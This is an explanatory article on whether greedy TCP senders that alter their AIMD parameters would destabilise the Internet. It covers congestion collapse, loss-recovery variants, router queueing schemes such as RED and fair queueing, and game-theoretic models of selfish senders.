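# Selfish Congestion Control: Would Greedy TCP Senders Destabilise the Internet?

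## How TCP senders share a link

The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), one of the basic protocols of the Internet, delivers a stream of data reliably from one computer to another. Its congestion control sets how fast the sender transmits. A TCP sender speeds up while its data arrives and slows down when the network loses some of it. Slowing down is voluntary, because congestion control runs in software on the sender's own machine, and whoever controls that machine can change the software so that it slows down less, or not at all.

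"Selfish Congestion Control: Would Greedy TCP Senders Destabilise the Internet?" examines what would happen if many people changed their TCP senders to try to take a larger share of a link. Each might gain speed at the expense of the others. Whether the network would then stop working, work badly or hardly suffer depends on how senders recover from packet loss and how routers choose which packets to drop.

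### Packets, queues and windows

A sender splits its data into packets, which routers forward from link to link to the receiver. The packets of one connection make up a flow. On a typical path, the link with the least spare capacity, called the bottleneck, limits the flows that cross it. When packets reach the bottleneck faster than it can carry them, the router in front of it stores the excess in a queue and drops packets when the queue is full. Routers usually don't notify the sender of a drop, so the sender has to infer the loss from acknowledgements, short packets in which the receiver reports how far the data has arrived without a gap.

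The congestion window is the maximum number of unacknowledged packets a sender may have in the network. The sender's rate is its window divided by the round-trip time, so a sender with a window of 10 packets and a round trip of 0.1 seconds transmits 100 packets per second. Each acknowledgement allows the sender to transmit a new packet. Acknowledgements return at the rate the bottleneck forwards packets, so new packets leave at that rate too. Jacobson (1988) described this as self-clocking in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*. It works well while acknowledgements keep returning, but without them the sender has nothing to time its packets by.

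### The collapse of 1986

Early TCP also had a window, but it was meant to keep a fast sender from overflowing the receiver's memory and took no account of the network between them. In October 1986, throughput between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Jacobson, who worked at the laboratory, called it the first of a series of congestion collapses, lasting states in which the network is busy but delivers little useful data.

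John Nagle had already explained the mechanism in *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* (1984). A TCP sender starts a timer when it transmits a packet and retransmits the packet if the timer expires before an acknowledgement arrives. As queues grow, the round-trip time increases, and timers begin to expire for packets that are still waiting in a queue. The senders then add copies of those packets to the same queues, until every packet crosses the network several times. Nagle called this condition stable because his group had deliberately put its own network into it and found that the network stayed there.

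Jacobson traced much of the trouble to the timer. The TCP specification suggested waiting for twice the average round-trip time, which he calculated could cope with a network load of at most 30 per cent. He and Mike Karels wrote a fix for Berkeley Unix that included a timer that also tracked how much the round-trip time varied. With a reliable timer, a missing acknowledgement nearly always meant that a packet had been dropped, and the cause was nearly always a full queue. Senders could therefore treat loss as the signal to slow down, without any change to the routers. The revised version of *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson and Karels, 1988) reported that routers commonly dropped a tenth of the packets that reached them.

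### Slow start and AIMD

A new sender does not know how much capacity the path has. Under Jacobson's slow start, it begins with a window of one packet and adds one packet for every acknowledgement, so the window doubles each round trip. It reaches W packets in about log₂ W round trips, which is faster than the name suggests. Jacobson compared two workstations with and without slow start on a path that could carry 20 kilobytes per second. Without it, the transfer used 35 per cent of that capacity and wasted the rest on retransmissions, while with it the sender lost about two seconds at the start and then ran at the full rate.

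Once the window nears a size that has caused congestion before, the sender switches to a more cautious rule called additive increase, multiplicative decrease (AIMD). Under AIMD(α, β), the sender adds α packets to its window in each round trip without loss and multiplies the window by β after a loss. (Some papers instead use β for the fraction of the window given up.) Standard TCP is AIMD(1, 1/2), and a sender with β = 1 does not reduce its window after a loss.

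The reasons for these two numbers are fairly loose. Jacobson argued that queues grow exponentially under congestion, so senders must back off at least as fast, which rules out subtracting a fixed amount. He called his argument for the factor of one half handwaving. If a sender is in slow start, half its present window has already got through. If it is already sending steadily, it probably lost a packet because one new sender arrived and now needs half the link. He thought the increase of one packet per round trip was "almost certainly too large". The current standard, *TCP Congestion Control* (Allman, Paxson and Blanton, 2009), is worded more strictly and says that a TCP "MUST NOT be more aggressive" than the algorithms it sets out. However, packets from a sender that breaks this rule, for example with α = 2 or β = 0.9, look like any other sender's.

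Besides limiting the total load, AIMD moves standard senders towards equal shares, as a worked example in the textbook chapter *Dynamics of TCP* illustrates. Two flows with the same round-trip time share a path that can hold 24 packets, queue included, and both lose a packet whenever their windows add up to more. One starts with a window of 20 and the other with a window of 1. Between losses both windows grow by one per round trip, so the gap between them stays the same. Each loss halves both windows and therefore the gap, which shrinks from 19 packets to 10, then to 5, 2 and 1, until the windows are equal after 33 round trips. The assumption that both flows lose packets at the same moments is doubtful, and the chapter itself calls it debatable. The result also depends on both senders following the same rule. If one of them adds two packets per round trip, it ends up with twice the other's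 throughput.

A short calculation connects a standard sender's rate to its losses. Suppose a flow loses one packet each time its window reaches C. The window then climbs from C/2 to C in about C/2 round trips, with an average of 3C/4, and in that time the sender transmits about (C/2) × (3C/4) = 3C²/8 packets. One of them is the lost one, so the loss rate p is 8/(3C²). If W stands for the average window, this works out as

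W = √(3/(2p)) ≈ 1.22/√p.

A loss rate of 1 per cent thus corresponds to a window of about 12 packets, and quadrupling the loss rate halves the window. The formula leaves out any time the sender spends waiting for a timer to expire, which is a serious omission for some versions of TCP.

### One lost packet and four

When a packet goes missing, the receiver cannot move its acknowledgement past the gap, so it sends a duplicate of its last acknowledgement for every later packet that arrives. One or two duplicates may only mean that packets arrived out of order. On the third, a modern sender treats the missing packet as lost and retransmits it without waiting for the timer, which is called fast retransmit. The sender's next step depends on its version of TCP. Tahoe and Reno are named after Berkeley Unix releases of 1988 and 1990, NewReno is a small change to Reno, and SACK adds selective acknowledgements,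 which tell the sender which packets beyond the gap have arrived.

In *Simulation-based Comparisons of Tahoe, Reno, and SACK TCP*, Fall and Floyd simulate all four versions with the same packet losses. The sender has a window of 15, and packets 14 to 28 are in transit. In the mildest case, the router drops only packet 14. The other fourteen packets arrive and produce fourteen duplicate acknowledgements, and every version retransmits packet 14 when the third one reaches the sender.

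Tahoe then cuts its window to a single packet and returns to slow start until the window reaches 7, half its old size. Reno sets its window directly to 7. It treats each further duplicate acknowledgement as proof that a packet has left the network, and once enough have arrived, it sends a new packet for each one. Packets 29 to 34 are therefore already on their way when the acknowledgement for the repaired gap arrives. This method, called fast recovery, keeps the acknowledgement clock running. NewReno and SACK do the same when only one packet is lost.

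If the router drops four of the fifteen packets (14, 24, 26 and 28), the other eleven arrive and produce eleven duplicate acknowledgements. The third duplicate again triggers the retransmission of packet 14.

- **Tahoe** starts over from a window of one. When the acknowledgement for packet 23 comes back it sends 24 and 25, then 26, 27 and 28. Packets 25 and 27 had arrived the first time, so part of this work is useless, but the sender never has to wait for its timer.
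- **Reno** halves its window to 7 and manages to send three new packets, 29 to 31. The acknowledgement for packet 23 ends fast recovery, although three gaps remain. The three new packets then produce three more duplicates, so the sender transmits packet 24 again and halves its window a second time, to 3. The next acknowledgement covers packet 25. Six packets are still unacknowledged, twice what the window allows, and nothing is left in the network that could produce another acknowledgement. The sender stands still until its timer expires, and then it restarts from a window of one.
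- **NewReno** treats the acknowledgement for packet 23 as evidence that packet 24 is missing as well. It stays in fast recovery, transmits packet 24 at once, and repairs the remaining gaps in the same way, one per round trip. The repair takes four round trips, and at the end the window is 7.
- **SACK** finds out about several gaps at a time. By the eleventh duplicate the sender has learned that packets 24 and 26 are missing and has transmitted both again. Packet 28 follows about one round trip after packet 14, where NewReno needs three. The window again ends at 7.

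With two losses in the simulation, Reno avoided a timeout but halved its window twice. Fall and Floyd calculated that it would have timed out if its window had been below 10. With three losses Reno almost always times out, and with four it always does. Tahoe, NewReno and SACK also time out when too few packets arrive to produce three duplicate acknowledgements, or when the network drops a retransmitted packet. However, they don't time out merely because many packets in a large window are lost.

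Fall and Floyd used artificially small buffers and arranged the losses by hand, so their simulations do not show how often this happens. To find out, they examined 2,299 recordings of real TCP transfers that Vern Paxson had collected. In 13 per cent of them, a fast retransmit was followed by a timeout for a packet that the sender had not yet retransmitted. This pattern indicates Reno's stall, which was therefore common in the mid-1990s.

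The difference matters a great deal to a greedy sender because an overfull queue can force a Reno sender to stop and restart from one packet, whatever value of β its owner has picked. A SACK sender mostly avoids this. In *Issues of TCP with SACK*, a rough draft note, Floyd (1996) asked whether SACK would therefore harm the network. She concluded that it would not, because a SACK sender still halves its window whenever it loses packets. She expected SACK senders to take bandwidth from Tahoe and Reno flows with large windows, which she thought would give people a reason to adopt SACK. Her conclusion that SACK is harmless depends on the halving, which a selfish sender would be tempted to drop.

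### Which packets the router drops

How many packets a flow loses at once depends on the kind of queue the router uses. In the simplest kind, drop-tail, the router sends packets in order of arrival and drops new arrivals only when the queue is full. In *IETF Recommendations Regarding Active Queue Management*, a document from the Internet's main standards body, Baker and Fairhurst (2015) acknowledge that drop-tail served the Internet well for years but list several faults. The queue can stay full or nearly full for long periods, which delays everyone's packets. TCP packets often travel in bursts, and a burst that meets a full queue loses several packets from the same flow. Many flows may lose packets in the same short interval, halve their windows together and leave the link partly idle. Sometimes a few flows fill nearly all of the queue and leave little room for others.

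Floyd and Jacobson (1993), in *Random Early Detection Gateways for Congestion Avoidance*, proposed a router rule that begins to drop packets before the queue is full. RED, as they called it, keeps a running average of the queue length that moves slowly enough to let short bursts pass. Below a minimum threshold it drops nothing. Between the minimum and a maximum threshold it computes a probability that rises in a straight line:

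p_b = max_p × (average − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

In one of their simulations the thresholds were 5 and 15 packets and max_p was 1/50. The drop probability was therefore 1 per cent at an average queue of 10 packets and rose to 2 per cent as the average approached 15. Once the average reached 15, RED dropped every arriving packet.

One refinement spaces out the drops. If the router has let n packets pass since its last drop, it drops the next one with probability p_b/(1 − n × p_b) instead of p_b. With p_b at 1 per cent, the chance of a drop doubles after 50 packets and reaches certainty after about 100, which prevents long runs without a drop. If the sender supports it, RED can mark a packet instead of dropping it, by setting a warning bit in the packet's header. RED keeps no record of individual flows, so a flow that sends a third of the packets gets about a third of the drops.

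RED's scattered drops tend to hit a flow one packet at a time, which Reno handles well. Drop-tail tends to produce bursts of losses that send Reno into a timeout. RED is therefore better for well-behaved traffic, but it also makes overfilling the network less risky for a Reno sender than it is under drop-tail.

RED is one form of active queue management, which covers any router rule that drops or marks packets before the queue is full. RED never became the norm on the Internet. Its thresholds and probability have to suit the traffic, and operators found it hard to predict the right values. Baker and Fairhurst therefore withdrew the older advice to make RED the default, but still recommended active queue management in general.

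### Two senders as players in a game

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. When it is applied to TCP, a sender's gain is usually measured by its goodput, the rate at which it delivers useful data, excluding retransmissions. A sender that transmits 20 packets per round trip, five of them repeats of lost packets, has a goodput of 15 packets per round trip.

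In this example, two senders, A and B, share a link that can deliver 24 packets per round trip, and each sender's owner can choose a moderate or a greedy setting. The figures below are invented, except that a greedy sender gets twice as much as a moderate one, as in the textbook's example with α = 2. When both are greedy, they lose so many packets that together they deliver only 18 per round trip.

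| Goodput, packets per round trip | B moderate | B greedy |
|---|---|---|
| A moderate | A 12, B 12 | A 8, B 16 |
| A greedy | A 16, B 8 | A 9, B 9 |

If B is moderate, A gets 16 packets with the greedy setting and 12 with the moderate one. If B is greedy, A gets 9 with the greedy setting and 8 with the moderate one. A therefore does better by being greedy in both cases, and the same holds for B. Both end up greedy with 9 packets each, although each would have had 12 if both had stayed moderate. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. A Nash equilibrium does not have to be good for any of the players.

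The price of anarchy measures how much selfishness harms a system. It is the ratio of the system's cost at its worst equilibrium to the lowest possible cost, so a value of 1 would mean no harm. Here the cost is the time the link needs to deliver a total of 720 packets. This takes 30 round trips at 24 packets per round trip and 40 at the equilibrium rate of 18, so the price of anarchy is 40/30, or about 1.33.

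Loss recovery affects the numbers in the table. Suppose greedy senders suffer frequent timeouts, so that a greedy sender delivers only 10 packets against a moderate sender and 6 against another greedy one. A moderate sender delivers 12 and 8 in the same two cases, so each sender does best to stay moderate whatever the other does. The price of anarchy is then 1, even though the senders are still selfish.

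### Three meanings of "destabilise"

People who fear that greedy senders would destabilise the Internet may have different outcomes in mind, and evidence for one outcome is often not evidence for another.

The most serious danger is congestion collapse, which Floyd (2000), in *Congestion Control Principles*, informally described as more load on the network leading to less useful work. Needless retransmissions caused the collapse of the 1980s. Another kind can occur when packets use capacity on one link and are then dropped on a later one. Jacobson measured a mild case of collapse from retransmissions when he ran four simultaneous transfers over a 25-kilobyte-per-second link, using senders that did not back off. They transmitted 25 per cent more than the link could carry. The link was always full, but a quarter of its capacity went to copies of packets that had already arrived.

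High packet loss is a less serious problem when the link stays fully used. Jacobson noted that his four senders would have shared the full 25 kilobytes per second if they had retransmitted only the packets the router discarded, and he called this behaviour "anti-social but not self-destructive". Selective acknowledgements let a sender come close to retransmitting only lost packets. The link then carries as much useful data as before, but the discarded packets still take up capacity on the way to the bottleneck, the queue stays long, and flows that handle losses badly suffer.

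Senders can get unfair shares of a link without collapse or heavy loss. When Jacobson repeated the test with senders that did back off, only 1 per cent of the packets were retransmissions and the link was full of useful data. Yet two of the four transfers ran at 8 kilobytes per second and two at 4.5, although none of the senders was greedy. The slower pair had receivers with older software that held back acknowledgements, so their senders transmitted in larger bursts and lost packets more than three times as often. A price of anarchy calculated from total goodput does not reflect this difference, because a split of 16 and 8 adds up to the same 24 packets as 12 and 12.

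## The fear of greedy senders, 1984 to 1999

Engineers worried about badly behaved senders before TCP had congestion control. In his 1984 memo on congestion collapse, Nagle reported that a few such computers could fill the gateways (now called routers) and block everyone else's traffic. He had seen this repeatedly on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet, and had spoken privately to the administrators responsible. The cause was poor software rather than greed, but the effect on other users was the same, and Nagle thought future routers would need some defence against such senders. He did not expect extra memory to help. It would delay the first dropped packets, but by then round trips would be longer and duplicates would make up even more of the traffic.

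### Nagle changes the rules

Nagle (1985), in *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage*, imagined a router with unlimited memory. Packets carried a lifetime, 15 seconds by default, after which routers discarded them. If packets arrive faster than the link can send them, the queue grows until the wait is as long as the lifetime. The router then discards the packets that have expired and forwards others that are about to expire, which the next router discards. No packet gets through, although both routers have unused memory. Nagle tested this on his own network and got 916 packets into one queue, but the test did not reach the state he had predicted because the TCP connection supplying the packets timed out before the wait reached their lifetime.

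In a first-in, first-out queue, a computer gets more of the link by sending more packets, even if total throughput falls. Nagle compared this to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding animals. Agreement to behave well tends to break down in large groups. Orders from an authority work if behaviour is easy to monitor, but good behaviour by a TCP sender is hard to define from the outside. He preferred what he called a market solution: changing the rules so that senders gain by behaving well. He expected companies to start tuning TCP to benefit their own customers, and already saw signs of this in the software of one popular workstation manufacturer.

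Nagle's new rule gave each source computer its own queue at the router, which would take one packet from each non-empty queue in turn. Suppose a link carries 12 packets per second, computers A and B each send 6, and C sends 24. If they share one queue and losses are spread evenly, a third of each computer's packets get through, so A and B get 2 each and C gets 8. With separate queues, each gets 4, and C's extra packets only lengthen its own queue. Nagle concluded that under this rule a computer would do best to keep exactly one packet waiting at each router, since it would never miss a turn and its packets would wait as little as possible.

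He admitted that a malicious computer could put many false source addresses on its packets and get a share for each. The rule also made individual routers fair but not the whole network, so he thought it best suited to choke points such as the entrance to a long-distance network.

### Fair queueing

Taking turns by packet favours senders of long packets. A computer that sends 1,000-byte packets gets ten times the bandwidth of one that sends 100-byte packets. Demers, Keshav and Shenker (1989), in *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm*, corrected this by working out what would happen if the router sent one bit from each flow in turn. For a packet of P bits that arrives during round R, the last bit would leave in round

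F = max(F_prev, R) + P,

where F_prev is the corresponding number for the flow's previous packet. The router sends whole packets in order of F. If one flow has packets of 1,000 bits and another has packets of 250, the long packets finish in rounds 1,000 and 2,000 and the short ones in rounds 250, 500, 750 and 1,000. Four short packets therefore leave for every long one. When its memory is full, the router drops the last packet of the flow with the longest queue but leaves F as it was, so the flow still pays for the dropped packet.

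Flows that need less than an equal share of the capacity get all they need, and the others divide the rest equally. If A in the earlier example sends only 2 packets per second, B and C get 5 each.

Demers and colleagues also had to decide who should count as a user. Equal shares per source would restrict busy file servers, and equal shares per program would encourage people to run more programs. They chose to count each pair of source and destination as a user, although a malicious sender could still take extra bandwidth by sending to many destinations. The router has to sort packets and keep a record for each user under any of these definitions, and later schemes tried to reduce this work by penalising only the heaviest flows.

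### Shenker's selfish users

Fair queueing limits the harm users can do to each other, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome when users are selfish. Shenker studied this problem with a simple model in *Making Greed Work in Networks* (1994). N users share one switch that can serve an average of one packet per unit of time. User i sends packets at random moments at an average rate r_i and has an average of c_i packets waiting. Each user picks the rate that maximises a utility function U_i(r_i, c_i), which rises with r_i and falls with c_i. Users may weigh the two differently, and the switch has no information about their preferences.

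If the rates add up to S, the average total queue is S/(1 − S), which is 4 packets at S = 0.8 and 9 at S = 0.9. As long as the switch never idles while packets wait, the order of service cannot change this total. It only determines whose packets wait. Under first-in, first-out service, each user's part of the queue is proportional to its rate:

c_i = r_i/(1 − S).

Shenker's alternative, Fair Share, gives a light user the queue it would have if everyone sent at that user's rate. For two users with r₁ no greater than r₂, this means

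c₁ = r₁/(1 − 2r₁) and c₂ = S/(1 − S) − c₁.

The switch can do this with priorities. It sends all of user 1's packets and an equal rate of user 2's packets before the rest of user 2's packets.

Suppose user 1 keeps sending at 0.2 while user 2 speeds up from 0.6 to 0.7. Under first-in, first-out service, user 1's queue doubles from 1 packet to 2. Under Fair Share, user 1's queue stays at 0.33 packets, and user 2 bears the whole increase.

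Ordinary queues fail because a user who speeds up pushes part of the extra waiting onto others, and so has a reason to speed up too much. Suppose ten users each have the utility r − c/36, where r is the user's rate and c is its queue. Under first-in, first-out service, the equilibrium is at a total load of S = 14/15, with 14 packets waiting. Under Fair Share, it is at S = 5/6, with 5 packets waiting. All ten users prefer the Fair Share outcome, in which each user's rate is about a tenth lower but its queue is nearly two-thirds shorter.

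Shenker proved several results for a broad class of service rules in which, among other conditions, no user's queue shrinks when another user sends more:

- Fair Share is the only rule in the class that always has exactly one Nash equilibrium.
- It is also the only one under which a user who has chosen the best available rate never envies another user's combination of rate and queue.
- Under Fair Share, any reasonable method of trial and error leads to the equilibrium. Under first-in, first-out service, a simple method of adjustment can be unstable with as few as three users.
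- No rule in the class makes every equilibrium efficient, meaning that nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. Fair Share does so when all users have the same preferences, as in the example of the ten users, while first-in, first-out service never does.

These results are strong, but the modelled network is quite unlike the Internet. Its switch never drops a packet, and its users have no windows, retransmissions or timeouts. The model gives a good reason to distrust first-in, first-out queues, but it does not show how much damage greedy TCP senders would do in them. Shenker considered fair queueing similar in spirit to Fair Share but did not claim a mathematical relation between them.

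Shenker thought selfishness could also be useful. He argued that requiring all users to follow the same algorithm would leave the network stuck with old technology, whereas selfish users could adjust their sending until they liked the result, much as people adjust the contrast on a television. He also expected cheating to be widespread, and counted opening several TCP connections at once as cheating.

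### Packets that die on the next link

In *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, Floyd and Fall (1999) wanted to keep congestion control in the senders and give people a reason to use it. They were mainly worried about programs that used the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), a simpler alternative to TCP that has no congestion control. In their simulations, three TCP flows shared a link (1.5 megabits per second, according to an earlier draft, Floyd and Fall, 1998) with one UDP flow that sent at a constant rate regardless of packet loss. With a first-in, first-out queue, the TCP flows backed off and the UDP flow got almost as much of the link's capacity as it tried to use. When the router served the flows in turn, the UDP flow got about a quarter of the capacity.

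Up to this point, the shared link was full of useful data. Floyd and Fall then slowed the last link on the UDP flow's path to 128 kilobits per second, about 9 per cent of the shared link's speed. The next router now dropped most of the UDP packets after they had crossed the shared link. As the UDP sender sped up, its goodput hardly changed, while the TCP flows' goodput fell steadily. Floyd and Fall called this congestion collapse from undelivered packets.

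In a smaller example of this waste, link 1 carries 1,000 packets per second and feeds link 2, which carries 100. A TCP flow crosses only link 1, and a UDP flow crosses both. If the UDP sender transmits 100 packets per second, they all arrive and leave room for 900 TCP packets, so the network delivers 1,000. If it transmits 900 and they all get onto link 1, only 100 TCP packets fit beside them. Link 2 still delivers 100 UDP packets, and the router in front of it drops the other 800. The network then delivers 200 packets per second instead of 1,000, although both links are full.

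Heavy loss can therefore be a serious problem even when the bottleneck stays busy. Jacobson thought that senders who retransmit only discarded packets are not self-destructive, but this is true only when there is a single congested link. Unlike the collapse of the 1980s, this kind of collapse ends once the load falls, but Floyd and Fall considered it the largest unresolved danger of congestion collapse.

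Serving flows in turn helped only in some cases. With a single UDP flow there was little waste. With three UDP flows and one TCP flow, total goodput on the shared link fell to 10 per cent of the maximum under first-in, first-out service and to 35 per cent when flows were served in turn. In the second case, the TCP flow got a quarter of the shared link and the UDP flows got the rest, but the last link could deliver UDP traffic equal to only about 9 per cent of the shared link's capacity, so the total was roughly 35 per cent.

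However, the UDP senders in these simulations were indifferent to congestion rather than greedy. A sender that wants more throughput gains nothing by transmitting 900 packets per second when only 100 can arrive. The simulations show how much damage such senders could do, but not whether selfish people would choose to send this way.

### Greedy senders and drop rates

Floyd later took up that question with Tom Kelly and Shenker. Kelly, Floyd and Shenker (2003), in *Patterns of Congestion Collapse*, gave each sender a benefit from the packets it delivers and a loss cost g for each packet it loses. In their simplest case, n senders share one first-in, first-out link and each delivered packet is worth 1. If g is at least n − 1, the equilibrium has no losses. Otherwise the drop rate is

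p = 1 − (n/(n − 1)) × g/(1 + g).

With g = 1, two senders lose no packets, ten lose 44 per cent of theirs, and a very large number lose about half. As g approaches zero, the drop rate approaches 100 per cent. The link's capacity does not appear in the formula, so a faster link would not reduce the losses.

Fair queueing brings the drop rate to zero in this model if each sender can predict its share of the link. If the share varies unpredictably, a sender that can tolerate losses may do best to keep sending too fast, to use extra capacity whenever it appears. Kelly and colleagues also studied senders with fixed rates on networks with several congested links. In some of these networks, fair queueing wasted less capacity on packets that were later dropped, and in others it wasted more, depending on the number and size of the competing flows.

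This is better evidence about greed than the UDP simulations, because the senders choose their rates. But the result depends heavily on g, which the model does not derive from how TCP repairs losses. Kelly and colleagues warned that their networks and utility functions were not realistic enough to predict actual loss rates.

### Restraining flows that ignore loss

Floyd and Fall wanted routers to keep their first-in, first-out queues and restrict only the worst offenders during congestion. A router using RED could identify the heaviest flows from its recent packet drops and apply any of three tests to them.

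The test with the strictest assumptions about TCP compares a flow with the fastest standard TCP sender. With a loss rate of 1 per cent, a round trip of 0.1 seconds and packets of 1,500 bytes, the formula W ≈ 1.22/√p gives such a sender a limit of roughly 1.5 megabits per second, and a much faster flow is suspect. But the router has no record of the flow's round-trip time, so the test must use an assumed value. If that value is too long, the router may punish an honest sender with a short path, and if it is too short, the router will miss many cheats.

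Another test is for flows that do not respond to losses. Floyd and Fall suggested restricting a flow if it still sends at 90 per cent or more of its old rate after the drop rate has more than quadrupled. An increase that large should at least halve a standard sender's rate. A sender could get around this test by starting much too fast and then slowing down when the drop rate rises.

The router could also restrict any flow that takes far more than an equal share while others are losing packets. This might restrict a standard TCP flow with a short round-trip time, so Floyd and Fall recommended holding such a flow to the bandwidth of the fastest unrestricted flow. For flows that ignored congestion, they considered a harsher penalty that would leave them with less bandwidth than a well-behaved flow gets. That would give people a real reason to use congestion control, but it could punish some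 by mistake.

Floyd and Fall preferred this to fair queueing partly because a first-in, first-out queue takes less processing and lets short bursts through without spreading them out. They also thought fair queueing gave each sender the wrong incentive, which was to try never to let its queue at the router run empty. Nagle had expected much the same behaviour and approved of it, but he assumed a sender that cares about delay and keeps only one packet waiting. A sender that cares only about throughput has little reason to stop at one, so Floyd and Fall's concern seems justified for large file transfers.

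They acknowledged that their own proposal was unfinished. It could catch only a small number of offenders among mostly well-behaved senders. If most senders stopped responding to losses, restrictions at individual routers could not prevent congestion collapse from undelivered packets.

The argument therefore still relied on most people behaving responsibly. In an early draft of *Congestion Control Principles*, Floyd (1999) called senders' continued use of congestion control "critical for maintaining the stability of the Internet". Yet she and Fall saw no concrete incentive for senders to use it, and sometimes an incentive not to. They did not think software companies' concern for their reputations would be enough. They feared a spiral in which senders became steadily more aggressive and loss rates kept rising. None of this work calculated where such a spiral would end if senders kept TCP's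 windows, retransmissions and timers, and each chose only how fast to speed up and how far to back off.

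## The 2002 TCP Game: Reno senders and drop-tail queues

In *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (2002), Akella, Seshan, Shenker and two colleagues worked out where such a spiral would end. They tested the conventional wisdom that the Internet stays stable only because most senders use "socially responsible" congestion control. The answer depended on how senders repair losses. With Reno-style recovery and drop-tail queues, greedy senders reach reasonably efficient equilibria, but with SACK the equilibria are very inefficient.

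### Players, choices and payoffs

Akella and colleagues analysed what they called the TCP Game for Tahoe, Reno and SACK. In the game, n TCP senders share one bottleneck. Sender i chooses its own AIMD parameters, α_i and β_i, and its payoff is its goodput (summarised in Christin, Grossklags and Chuang, 2004, *Near rationality and competitive equilibria in networked systems*).

In the model by Kelly, Floyd and Shenker, senders chose their rates directly, and the modellers had to supply a penalty g for loss. The TCP Game has no g. A lost packet hurts a sender only because TCP must resend it, reduces the window and may stop to wait for a timer. The penalty for a loss therefore follows from the design of TCP and differs between Tahoe, Reno and SACK.

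Akella and colleagues used analysis and simulation to find the Nash equilibria of this game, and then asked whether the network runs efficiently at them. The simplest kind is symmetric, with all senders making the same choice. To test whether α = 3 is a symmetric equilibrium for ten flows, one gives nine of them α = 3 and tries every possible value for the tenth. If the tenth flow gets its highest goodput at α = 3, no sender has a reason to change, so α = 3 is an equilibrium. If it does better at α = 5, one repeats the test with another common value. Either parameter can be held at its standard value while the other varies, which separates the incentive to speed up faster from the incentive to back off less.

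Formulas are enough for much of this analysis as long as senders never time out. Timeouts depend on exactly which packets the queue drops, so simulation is more useful for studying them.

### What greed gains without timeouts

Suppose that all flows have the same round-trip time and that every flow loses a packet whenever the windows add up to more than the path can hold. Let T be the number of round trips between losses and C_i the window of flow i when a loss occurs. The loss reduces the window to β_i C_i. Before the next loss, the flow has to regain (1 − β_i)C_i packets at α_i packets per round trip, so

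C_i = α_i T/(1 − β_i).

The flow's average window lies halfway between β_i C_i and C_i, which makes it (1 + β_i)C_i/2. Since T is the same for every flow, each flow's share of the link is proportional to

α_i(1 + β_i)/(1 − β_i).

A standard flow has a value of 1 × 1.5/0.5 = 3. If one of ten flows doubles its α, its value becomes 6 while the other nine stay at 3. Its share rises from 10 per cent to 6/33, or 18.2 per cent, and each of the others falls to 9.1 per cent.

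Ignatenko and Synetskyi (2017), in *Evolutionary game of N competing AIMD connections*, derived the same proportions for an idealised drop-tail link. They also proved that the flows settle into a single repeating cycle whatever their starting rates, as long as every loss brings the load back below capacity. A flow therefore gains no lasting advantage by arriving first. Akella and colleagues used a matching formula for SACK senders who all keep the same β. As Christin and colleagues report it, sender i's goodput is

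c × α_i/(A + α_i),

where c is the capacity of the link and A is the sum of all the other senders' values of α. With α_i = 2 and A = 9, this again gives 18.2 per cent.

The gain is smaller if losses strike flows independently. Suppose the router drops each packet with the same probability p, no matter whose it is. A flow with a window that swings between βC and C takes (1 − β)C/α round trips to climb back and sends (1 − β²)C²/(2α) packets on the way. One of them is lost, so that number equals 1/p, and the average window works out as

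W = √(α(1 + β)/(2(1 − β)p)).

For α = 1 and β = 1/2, this is the standard formula, √(3/(2p)). All flows have the same p, so their shares are proportional to the square root of the earlier expression. The flow that doubles its α gets √2/(√2 + 9), or 13.6 per cent. It gains less than under synchronised losses, where all flows back off equally often, because here it sends more packets than the others and so backs off more often.

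The table gives the share of one greedy flow that competes with nine standard ones.

| Greedy flow's setting | All flows lose together | Losses fall independently |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0.5 (standard) | 10% | 10% |
| α = 2, β = 0.5 | 18.2% | 13.6% |
| α = 4, β = 0.5 | 30.8% | 18.2% |
| α = 1, β = 0.75 | 20.6% | 14.5% |
| α = 1, β = 0.9 | 41.3% | 21.9% |

Real queues fall between the two columns. An overflowing drop-tail queue often drops packets from many flows within a short interval, so it is closer to the middle column, while RED's random drops are closer to the right one. In both columns, backing off by a tenth instead of a half helps a sender more than quadrupling α.

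Under both formulas, a larger α or β always brings a larger share, whatever the other senders do, so a greedy sender has no reason to stop raising them. If all ten flows double their α, each is back at 10 per cent, but they fill the path twice as fast and overflow the queue twice as often.

### How expensive a loss must be

Whether this matters to the senders depends on how much an overflow harms them. Ignatenko and Synetskyi model this harm in their game by subtracting a penalty from each flow's average throughput, equal to a number λ times how often the link overflows. They found that when λ is small, the most aggressive setting is always the best choice.

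A small case shows how large λ has to be. Two flows share a link that carries 24 packets per round trip and has no queue. Both keep β at 1/2, and each chooses between α = 1 and α = 2. The formulas give these average throughputs, in packets per round trip:

| | B: α = 1 | B: α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: α = 1 | A 9, B 9; overflow every 6 round trips | A 6, B 12; overflow every 4 |
| A: α = 2 | A 12, B 6; overflow every 4 | A 9, B 9; overflow every 3 |

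The total is always 18 rather than 24, because without a queue the link is partly idle after both flows halve their windows. Whatever B does, A gains 3 packets per round trip by moving to α = 2, but the move also causes one additional overflow every 12 round trips. Being greedy therefore benefits A only if an overflow reduces A's deliveries by fewer than 3 × 12 = 36 packets.

A sender that only has to retransmit one packet is far below that threshold. The table already includes the throughput it gives up by halving its window. But a flow that averages 9 packets per round trip and sends nothing for five round trips misses the chance to send 45 packets, and it loses more throughput while rebuilding its window from one packet. If overflows cause timeouts, the greedy setting becomes worse for both players.

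In this model, λ is the same for every flow and does not depend on how many packets a flow loses at a time. Under Reno, however, the penalty for a greedy sender grows with its own α.

### Overshooting a full queue

When a drop-tail queue is full, each packet that leaves makes room for one more. A sender with a constant window sends packets at about the rate that room appears, so the packets that don't fit are the extra ones from senders that are still enlarging their windows. A sender takes about one round trip to detect a loss, and in that time it adds α packets to its window. It therefore loses about α packets at each overflow, which is about one packet when α = 1 and about four when α = 4.

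A drop-tail queue drops whichever packet arrives while it is full, so one sender's extra packet can cause the loss of another's, and an honest sender with a badly timed burst can lose several. But the flow that grows fastest will usually lose the most packets from one window.

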